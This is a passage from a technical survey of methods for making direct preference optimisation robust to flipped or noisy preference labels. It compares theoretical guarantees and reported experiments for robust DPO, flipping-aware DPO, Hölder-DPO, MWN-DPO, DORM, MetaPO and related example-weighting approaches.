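where c is a constant and K depends on how far apart the clusters are. The flip rate appears only in the condition, so noise below the threshold does not weaken the guarantee at all. To keep the threshold above ε, n must grow at least like 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithms. Moving from a flip rate of 0.3 to 0.4 therefore takes at least four times as many pairs. When ε reaches one half, the expected error is exactly 50 percent, and just below that point it rises roughly in a straight line.

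Im and Li extend the theorem to a second kind of noise, in which an annotator prefers y₁ with probability σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/ω). A larger ω moves this probability closer to 1/2, and most errors occur when the two rewards are close. The guarantee changes only by terms of order 1/d. They also expect it to hold when each pair has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. This seems too optimistic if the flips depend on the features, since errors concentrated on one kind of prompt can change the direction of learning as well as weaken it.

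The formal conditions are much narrower than the explanation:

- Training must stop very early. For DPO, the time limit keeps u between about −0.01 and 0.01, so the implied preference stays between 49.75 and 50.25 percent. The model has learned which answer is better but hardly anything about how much better it is.
- The centres of the two clusters must be more than 157 degrees apart, or nearly opposite.
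- Another condition allows such a wide angle only if log n exceeds 24, which means more than 26 billion pairs. This condition serves to simplify one small term in the proof, so a more careful argument might relax it.

In more realistic tests, they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic datasets of statements that do or do not fit a particular behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. The features separated the two classes better for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy eventually declined roughly linearly for both behaviours, but the decline began at a higher flip rate for the better-separated one. An instruction-tuned version of the model, whose features separated the classes more widely for both behaviours, was the most robust, and a smaller model with less separation was the least. The pattern was similar for all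 three losses.

These results support the predicted effect of separation, but they don't show that the theorem's numerical conditions hold. Im and Li report feature vectors of length about 140 and distances of 5 and 18 between the class averages. If both measurements use the same scale, the averages are only about 2 and 8 degrees apart. The responses were at most six tokens long. Ranking two fixed short answers correctly is nearly the whole task in that setting, but a chatbot can produce many responses that appear in no pair.

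### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Robust DPO corrects every pair by the same amount, but in flipping-aware DPO, Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip rate ε. If the policy assigns probability p to the recorded label being the true preference, the probability of recording that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

They prove that, with unlimited data and correct flip rates, this loss has the same minimiser as DPO on clean labels. For a single pair, this is because the best prediction of the recorded label is the noisy posterior q, and if ε is not one half, only p = η produces it. The theorem does not involve the sample size n, so it gives no rate at which a policy trained on finite data approaches the clean optimum.

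The argument also depends on the policy class containing the target. If a model must give the same prediction for the two equally common prompts from earlier, whose clean posteriors are 0.8 and 0.4, its best prediction on clean data is 0.6. But if the first prompt has no flips and the second has a flip rate of 0.4, minimising the flipping-aware loss gives 0.79, even with both rates known exactly. The average clean loss then rises from 0.673 to 0.766.

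The gradient shows where this distortion comes from. Xu and colleagues find that the new loss multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by

(1 − 2ε)p/((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

This is the ideal weight p/(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) times 1 − 2ε, with the policy's current p in place of the unknown clean probability. Flipping-aware DPO is therefore a form of example weighting. At a flip rate of 0.3, a pair has a weight of 0.55 if the policy gives its recorded label a probability of 0.9, and 0.12 if that probability is 0.1. The extra factor 1 − 2ε gives noisier pairs less influence, which changes the compromise a restricted model makes between pairs. If ε exceeds one half, the weight is negative and training pushes the policy away from the recorded label, which non-negative weights cannot do.

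In practice, Xu and colleagues learn the flip rates from the noisy pairs. They use logistic regression to predict each rate from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards, and they alternate between training this flip model and training the policy. They prove in their second theorem that gradient descent on the flip model converges quickly if the features vary enough and the policy is already correct.

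The theorems are circular because one assumes correct flip rates to prove that the policy is correct, while the other assumes a correct policy to prove that the flip rates are correct. Neither covers a start with both wrong. Noisy labels alone cannot separate η from ε, so the result depends on the flip model having the right form. The convergence claim also seems too strong as stated. Xu and colleagues treat fitting the flip model as a convex problem, but for a fixed policy the loss on each pair stays between −log p and −log(1 − p), and a bounded function cannot be convex over all parameter values unless it is constant. The claim may still hold near the correct flip model.

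### Robustness to gross errors

A flipped label harms DPO most where the model's probability for the opposite label is highest. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes a loss, Hölder-DPO, under which such a label has almost no influence.

Influence here means how fast the best parameters move as the proportion of flipped pairs mixed into clean data grows from zero. A loss is called redescending if the influence of a flipped pair falls to zero as the pair becomes more extreme. DPO's gradient has the factor 1 − p, where p is again the probability the policy gives the recorded label. For a flipped pair with a true reward difference of 5, p is 0.007 and the factor is 0.993. In Hölder-DPO, the part of the influence that depends on the flipped pair has the factor p^a(1 − p) for some positive a. With a = 1, this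 factor is 0.007 for the same pair, and it approaches zero as the true difference grows. The proof that Hölder-DPO is redescending also requires that the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, robust DPO and three other variants are not redescending. Robust DPO is still unbiased when given the correct flip rate, because the strong influence of flipped labels then cancels on average. Hölder-DPO instead limits the influence of each extreme error and does not require users to supply a flip rate.

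It needs a different assumption, that flipped labels have a probability close to zero under the correct policy. They then contribute almost nothing to the objective near the clean optimum. In one version of the loss, they only multiply the objective by a constant there, even if they are common. The assumption suits obvious mistakes, such as a preference for gibberish, but not pairs on which people disagree. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, flipping a vote for the majority choice produces a label with a probability of 0.4 under the correct policy.

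The trained policy can also be used to find mislabelled pairs by ranking pairs according to p, but deleting the lowest-ranked pairs would also remove honest minority votes. The influence result describes the first-order effect of a small amount of contamination. It does not bound the error from finite data or the average reward of the policy's responses.

### What a bound for learned weights would need

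None of these four papers proves a bound for a policy whose example weights come from a clean set:

| Work | Result | Main premises | Clean set? | Learned weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Bound on average reward with n pairs | Bradley–Terry, target in the class, known flip rate, coverage | No | No |
| Im and Li | Bound on wrongly ranked new pairs | Two well-separated clusters, very short training | No | No |
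| Xu and colleagues | Same minimiser as clean data | Correct flip rate for every pair, target in the class | No | Implicitly, through flip rates learned from noisy pairs |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Vanishing influence of extreme flips | Flipped labels nearly impossible under the correct policy | No | No, a fixed formula |

The recovery theorem of Qu and colleagues does include a clean set and learned weights, but assumes unlimited data. A finite-sample bound could start from the inequality for J and replace the excess loss with the four parts of the excess clean risk:

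J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √((2C/σ′(B)) · (validation gap + outer optimisation error + sampling error + excess clean risk at w°))

This again assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the target. Errors in the weights enter through the excess risk at w°, the best weights available to the method. The recovery equation u = logit q + log(w₊/w₋) shows how sensitive the policy is to these errors. If w₊/w₋ is 10 percent too high, u is too high by 0.095, and with β = 0.1 the policy's probability ratio is 2.6 times its correct value.

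Combining the existing bounds this way gives a weak guarantee. In the invented example from the first section, the four parts add up to 0.07. With B = 2 and C = 10, the bound on the loss of value is then 3.7, when the largest possible value is 4. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.2, the excess clean risk would have to be below about 0.0002. Even for a fixed list of 290 weightings, getting the validation gap alone that low would take about 260 million clean pairs. The guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/√m and the last step takes a square root, so the final bound shrinks only as 1/m^(1/4). Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this slower rate in their leading term by bounding the error in the parameters directly, and a theorem for learned weights would probably have to do the same.

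The bounds being combined must also hold for the same training procedure. Robust DPO's bound applies to a model that fully minimises its loss, Im and Li's applies to the start of training, and the stability bounds for gradient search over example weights require step sizes that shrink. With a flexible network and long training, the example weights may stop affecting the result unless they reach zero.

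The most promising case is probably a log-linear policy on fixed features with a squared penalty on its parameters, which makes the inner problem strongly convex. If one learns a small weighting function on a separate half of the noisy pairs, existing theorems cover most of the individual parts. One would still have to show how errors in the weighting function affect the policy's parameters, and account for the bias that the penalty adds.

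Coverage would still be a separate assumption, and it applies to the clean set as well as the noisy one. If both contain only pairs from the reference model, reweighting them cannot provide evidence about responses that model almost never generates. Verified comparisons between the trained policy's responses and the reference model's would provide that evidence. In the three-response example, a few of these comparisons would be enough to expose the failure, because 97 percent of the trained policy's responses are the wrong answer C.

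## What experiments in preference learning show

Qu and colleagues tested their recovery theorem on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They used human preferences on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and 152,124 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They randomly swapped the two responses in 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training pairs, then trained with DPO for one pass over the data.

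The weighting function takes two inputs for each pair: the implicit reward difference u, here the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus that of the other, and the sum of the two implicit rewards. A network with 1,266 parameters turns these into a slope a and an offset b, and the weight is σ(au + b). Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so the initial weights are σ(u), which is the probability p that the policy gives to the recorded label.

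MWN-DPO, the version that follows the theorem most closely, adjusts this function every ten training steps to lower the DPO loss on the clean set, using 64 clean pairs each time. Training therefore goes through the clean set about 70 times for the summaries and 60 times for the dialogues, but only once through the noisy set.

The single pass helps because the policy computes each pair's p before training on that pair, so p is close to a prediction on held-out data. A single pass also gives the policy little chance to memorise wrong labels, and such memorisation makes positive weights lose their influence in long training.

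### How the clean sets were made

The clean set for the summaries has 256 pairs, sampled to include every category of Reddit post, and the one for the dialogues has 512. Qu and colleagues used three language models to judge each pair and reversed the original label only when all three disagreed with it.

This removes obvious mistakes but also some honest disagreement. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer y₁ and all three models rank it above y₂. Every vote for y₂ in the clean set then becomes a vote for y₁, and the clean set's posterior for the pair is 1 instead of 0.8. Ideal weights for such a clean set would make u increase without limit.

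### Clean-set weighting against simpler methods

Qu and colleagues compared MWN-DPO with several methods that use no clean set. One of them, Robust DPO, corrects the loss for a known flip rate, and they gave it the true rate. This is a smaller advantage than it seems, because 256 pairs with both clean and noisy labels are enough to estimate a flip rate of 30 percent to within about 6 points.

Dr.DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation to DPO. At the setting used here, it minimises the negative log of the batch average of e^(−loss). For the DPO loss, e^(−loss) equals p, so each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to p. Qu and colleagues also tested p itself as a fixed weight.

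For each method, GPT-5.1 compared responses to 800 test prompts with the responses of ordinary DPO trained at the same flip rate. It judged each comparison in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the percentage of wins:

| Data and flip rate | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | Fixed weight p | MWN-DPO (clean set) | Learned weights, no clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
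| Summaries, 20% | 45.4 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Summaries, 30% | 53.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Summaries, 40% | 52.4 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Dialogues, 20% | 44.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Dialogues, 30% | 49.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Dialogues, 40% | 41.4 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

Because some comparisons are ties, a method can beat ordinary DPO with a win rate below 50 percent. For example, on the dialogues with 40 percent of preference labels flipped, robust DPO won 41 percent of comparisons and lost 19 percent.

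With 800 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 5 points. MWN-DPO clearly beat Dr.DPO in two of the six settings, by 13 points each time. In the other four, they were within 3 points of each other, and Dr.DPO was ahead in three. MWN-DPO was ahead of robust DPO by 7 to 24 points in five settings and slightly behind in the sixth.

The margin of error doesn't cover differences between training runs, which may be large, because each setting was run only once. On the summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, the method in the last column had win rates of 54.6, 61.6 and 50.9 percent at confidence thresholds of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. The table uses 0.6, which Qu and colleagues chose as a compromise after comparing the three, so the method's lead in that row may be partly luck.

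### What the simpler methods reveal about the theory

The columns for Dr.DPO and the fixed weight are almost the same, as the formula predicts. Neither method targets the clean optimum. Weighting the DPO loss by p gives the same gradient as maximising p. For a pair with a noisy posterior of 0.62, the average of p over the recorded labels keeps rising as u grows, so u has no finite target. Both methods learn which response is better but not by how much, yet they matched the clean-set weights in four of six settings. Win rates are probably insensitive to the strength of a preference, although that strength matters a great deal in the DPO loss and the recovery theorem.

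The fixed weight, p, did no better than robust DPO at 40 percent flips, even though this is close to one half, the flip rate at which a correct p would be the ideal weight up to a constant. The likely reason is that the policy's own p is least accurate when the labels are noisiest. On the summaries, a clean set also helped most at 40 percent flips.

Robust DPO's results are harder to explain. The method targets the clean optimum and was given the correct flip rate, yet it did worse than Dr.DPO at 20 and 30 percent flips. The variance of the corrected loss could be responsible. But that variance grows quickly with the flip rate, so robust DPO would be expected to fall further behind at 40 percent, and it was slightly ahead of Dr.DPO there on both datasets.

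Another method, cDPO, performed worse than ordinary DPO in all six settings. It replaces each recorded label with a mixture of both labels, giving the opposite label a share equal to the flip rate. This applies the noise a second time instead of undoing it. For a pair on which 80 percent of people prefer y₁, random flips at a rate of 0.3 reduce the recorded preference to 62 percent, and cDPO then trains towards 55 percent.

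### Did the weights find the flipped pairs?

Qu and colleagues report average weights only for their main method, which needs no clean labels. It takes the policy's confident predictions as labels for the same pairs after the prompt has been translated from English into Chinese and back. They checked the accuracy of such labels using a policy trained on unflipped data. At the chosen threshold, 83 percent of its confident predictions agreed with the original labels on the summaries, and 76 percent on the dialogues. A policy trained on flipped labels would probably do worse. The outer problem thus had a less accurate signal than the clean set but many more pairs, and the resulting policies were about as good as those trained using the clean set.

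The table compares the average weights with ideal weights for pairs on which people split 80 to 20. Only ratios are comparable, because the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary.

| Data and flip rate | Unflipped | Flipped | Flipped ÷ unflipped | Ideal ratio | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 20% |
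| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Dialogues, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Dialogues, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Dialogues, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 39% |

The ideal ratio is above zero because some flips turn a minority vote into a majority one, which gets a high weight. If people agreed more, the ideal ratio would be lower. The ratio of 0.46 on the summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped would be about ideal if nearly 90 percent of people agreed on each pair.

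As the flip rate rises, the learned weights separate flipped from unflipped pairs less sharply, although the ideal weights would separate them more sharply. On the dialogues with 40 percent of pairs flipped, weighting reduced the flipped pairs' share only from 40 percent to 39. The weighting function could express stronger corrections, so weighting probably failed because the policy's implicit rewards no longer distinguished the two groups.

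However, average weights don't explain the win rates. The highest win rate in the experiment, 74 percent, came from the dialogues at 30 percent flips, where the flipped pairs still had 24 percent of the total weight. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, so a low weight on those pairs affects training more than the averages indicate.

### Weights for whole datasets

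In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the nested problem to reward models. They trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 50,000 examples from five datasets, some labelled by people and some synthetic. They start with higher weights on examples where the model is uncertain and lower weights on those where its prediction disagrees with the label. The outer problem then adjusts the weights, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. To save computation, they give all examples in a dataset the same weight.

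The trusted data are 700 to 2,000 held-out examples from each of the five datasets used for training, so any common labelling errors are in both the training and trusted data. With 3,500 held-out examples in total, the method reached 90.2 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. Ordinary training reached 85.3 percent, even though its training data included the held-out examples. A DPO policy trained on labels from the method's reward model also won 61.2 percent of comparisons against one trained on labels from the ordinary reward model, as scored by a third reward model.

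The update rule also trains the main model directly on the clean-set loss. The bounds on the validation gap assume that the clean set affects the model only through the example weights, so they don't apply here. RewardBench is separate from both the training set and the clean set, so its scores are still valid measurements.

In a test with a smaller model and 10,000 held-out examples, the method beat ordinary training by 2.7 points without added label flips and by 3.6 points when 20 percent of the training labels were flipped. Most of the benefit therefore did not come from handling the flipped labels. One weight per dataset cannot separate wrong labels from right ones if random flips are spread evenly over the datasets.

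### Weights from a pair's training history

*Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) presents MetaPO, which weights preference pairs using a function with only seven parameters. The function's inputs are the current value and a running average of three quantities: how strongly the policy ranks a pair in line with its label, how much that ranking has fluctuated, and how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

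AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B won 51.6 percent of these comparisons when trained with MetaPO, 49.8 percent with FocalPO, which weights each pair by a fixed power of p, and 47.5 percent with ordinary DPO. These figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point.

MetaPO learns its weights on about 3 percent of the same preference data, without any extra checking of the labels. The labels in the two sets therefore have the same posterior, so with unlimited data the weights would have nothing to correct. Any gain must come from finite samples, the limits of the model or some other part of the method.

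One such part is an extra term in the outer objective that rewards larger margins on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. Without it, the win rate fell to 50.3 percent, only half a point above FocalPO's. The term has no finite optimum, so it pulls the policy away from the clean preference strengths. It still raised the win rate, which is another sign that win rates and preference loss measure different things.

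### Finding wrong labels with other signals

*Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses a small clean set to train a weighting function with three inputs: the DPO loss, the model's uncertainty as it generates text, and the difference in perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model) between the two responses. A weighting function needs only the loss if labels flip at a constant rate and the model is already at the clean optimum, but the paper shows that practice can be far from this case.

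With 30 percent noise in one version of the Anthropic dialogues, a weighting function that used only the loss gave 88.4 percent accuracy on test pairs. Using only the perplexity difference gave 95.8 percent, and using all three signals gave 97.1 percent. Accuracy of 97 percent is possible only when the test labels are nearly unanimous and predictable. Perplexity may be less useful where reasonable people disagree.

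The perplexity signal comes from PerpCorrect, which Kong, Xu and colleagues published in 2024. PerpCorrect uses the clean set to learn which perplexity differences indicate a wrong label, then flips the labels it identifies. A correctly flipped label keeps a pair that a zero weight would discard. But if the label is a sincere minority vote, flipping it does more damage than a low weight, because the vote then counts for the other side. In tests by Li, Zhao and Zhang, learned weights gave higher accuracy than PerpCorrect at every noise level from 0 to 40 percent.

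RE-PO needs no clean set. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely each label is to be correct, weight the pairs by that probability, retrain and repeat. If ε is the flip rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability as

(1 − ε)p/((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

This is the ideal weight multiplied by 1 − ε, if p is the true clean probability of the recorded label. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliability of annotators, but only with unlimited data or full batches and a perfectly calibrated model. The guarantee for flipping-aware DPO has the same weakness. In experiments on Mistral and Llama 3 models, RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 percent over the standard versions of the same methods.

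None of these signals adds evidence about responses missing from the training pairs. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) addresses this problem with a small learned model that determines where the current policy should generate new responses and how to weight old and new pairs. The method beat existing ones on three benchmarks and reduced the cost of labelling new responses by 42 percent. MetaPO also benefited from new responses. Combining its weights with three rounds of DPO on fresh data gave a win rate of 52.8 percent, compared with 51.6 for the weights alone and 50.2 for the fresh data alone.

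### The size and quality of the clean set

The methods differ widely in how much trusted data they use and how much they ask of it:

| Method | Trusted data | What the outer problem chooses |
|---|---|---|
| MWN-DPO | 256 or 512 pairs, checked by three language models | 1,266 parameters |
| DORM | 3,500 to 10,000 held-out examples, no separate check | Five dataset weights |
| MetaPO | About 3 percent of the training data, unchecked | Seven parameters |

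In the summarisation experiment, MWN-DPO's weighting function has about five parameters for every clean pair. The bound based on the number of candidate functions is then far above the largest possible loss, so it can't explain why the method worked. Qu and colleagues did not vary the size of the clean set or compare the policy's loss on that set with its loss on new clean pairs, so their results don't show whether the weighting function overfitted.

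MetaPO provides better evidence on both size and flexibility. Its win rate rose from 50.3 percent with 500 validation pairs to 51.6 percent with 2,000, then stayed level up to 10,000. Replacing the seven-parameter function with a network of 2,145 parameters made no visible difference, although it would make the counting bound about 17 times as large. The stability bound fits this result better, because it depends on the number of outer steps instead of parameters, and MetaPO takes only about 57 steps. Taking ten times as many didn't hurt performance either.

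Li and colleagues also cite a validation loss that fell in every epoch as a sign that MetaPO does not overfit. This is weak evidence, since the weights were chosen to lower that loss. The rise in AlpacaEval scores over the same three epochs is more convincing. MetaPO's lead over ordinary DPO stayed at about 4 points throughout, so the weights kept their effect.

Flipping 10 percent of the validation labels lowered MetaPO's win rate from 51.6 to 50.9 percent, and flipping 20 percent lowered it to 49.8 percent. This is the same win rate as FocalPO, which uses a fixed formula and needs no validation set.

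For DORM, increasing the held-out set from 3,500 to 10,000 examples raised the RewardBench score from 90.2 to 91.5 percent. But when the weights were learned without the starting estimates, the score rose by only 0.3 points, no more than it did when ordinary training used the same extra examples. The original 3,500 examples may already have been enough to determine the five weights well.

None of the experiments with MWN-DPO, DORM and MetaPO includes a model trained on the clean data alone. In the early image experiments, that comparison showed how much the noisy set contributed. In preference learning, it would require fine-tuning the same model on only the 256 or 512 clean pairs, which takes little compute. Without it, the results show that weighting can beat unweighted training on noisy data, but not that adding the noisy data improves on training with the clean pairs alone.

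### Random flips and real disagreement

The flip rates in these experiments resemble published estimates of noise in preference data. Zhang and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023) for a range of 19 to 37 percent in crowd workers' choices, and Gao and colleagues (2024) for 20 to 40 percent across question answering, summarisation and dialogue. But what these figures mean depends on how the noise was measured. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, two honest judges will disagree 32 percent of the time. An estimate that compares one person's choices with another's could therefore show 19 percent disagreement without any errors if the average pair splits about 89 to 11, and 37 percent if it splits about 76 to 24.

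The experiments add random flips to labels that already contain this disagreement. In Qu and colleagues' test of confident predictions, the policy trained on unflipped data matched the original labels less often on the dialogues than on the summaries, so the dialogue labels may have been noisier from the start. If a quarter were already wrong, randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels would leave 45 percent wrong, which could explain why no method did well in that setting.

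Random flips are also the easiest kind of noise to correct. If real annotators favour longer answers, a function of u and the sum of implicit rewards can correct this bias only if those two numbers indicate which answer is longer. A harder test would flip labels only when the longer answer was worse, but none of the controlled tests of MWN-DPO and DORM did this.

Results on natural data are encouraging but harder to interpret. Li, Zhao and Zhang report consistent gains on WebGPT and Chatbot Arena, two datasets with real human disagreement. On 100 pairs, MetaPO's weights had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of quality, compared with 0.41 for FocalPO's. In one pair, the prompt asked whether to invest in cryptocurrency, and the answer labelled as better stressed decentralisation while the other stressed the risks. Li and colleagues considered both answers reasonable and the label arbitrary.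 MetaPO gave the pair a low weight because the policy's ranking of the two answers had fluctuated. Such low weights limit the harm from arbitrary labels, but they also reduce the influence of pairs on which people disagree on how the policy answers such questions.

The results of Qu and colleagues are also uncertain because language models corrected the clean set and another language model judged which responses were better. If all these models are biased towards the same style, MWN-DPO could learn that style from the clean set and win more comparisons because of it, even if people don't prefer its responses. Human ratings of the same responses would show whether this happened.
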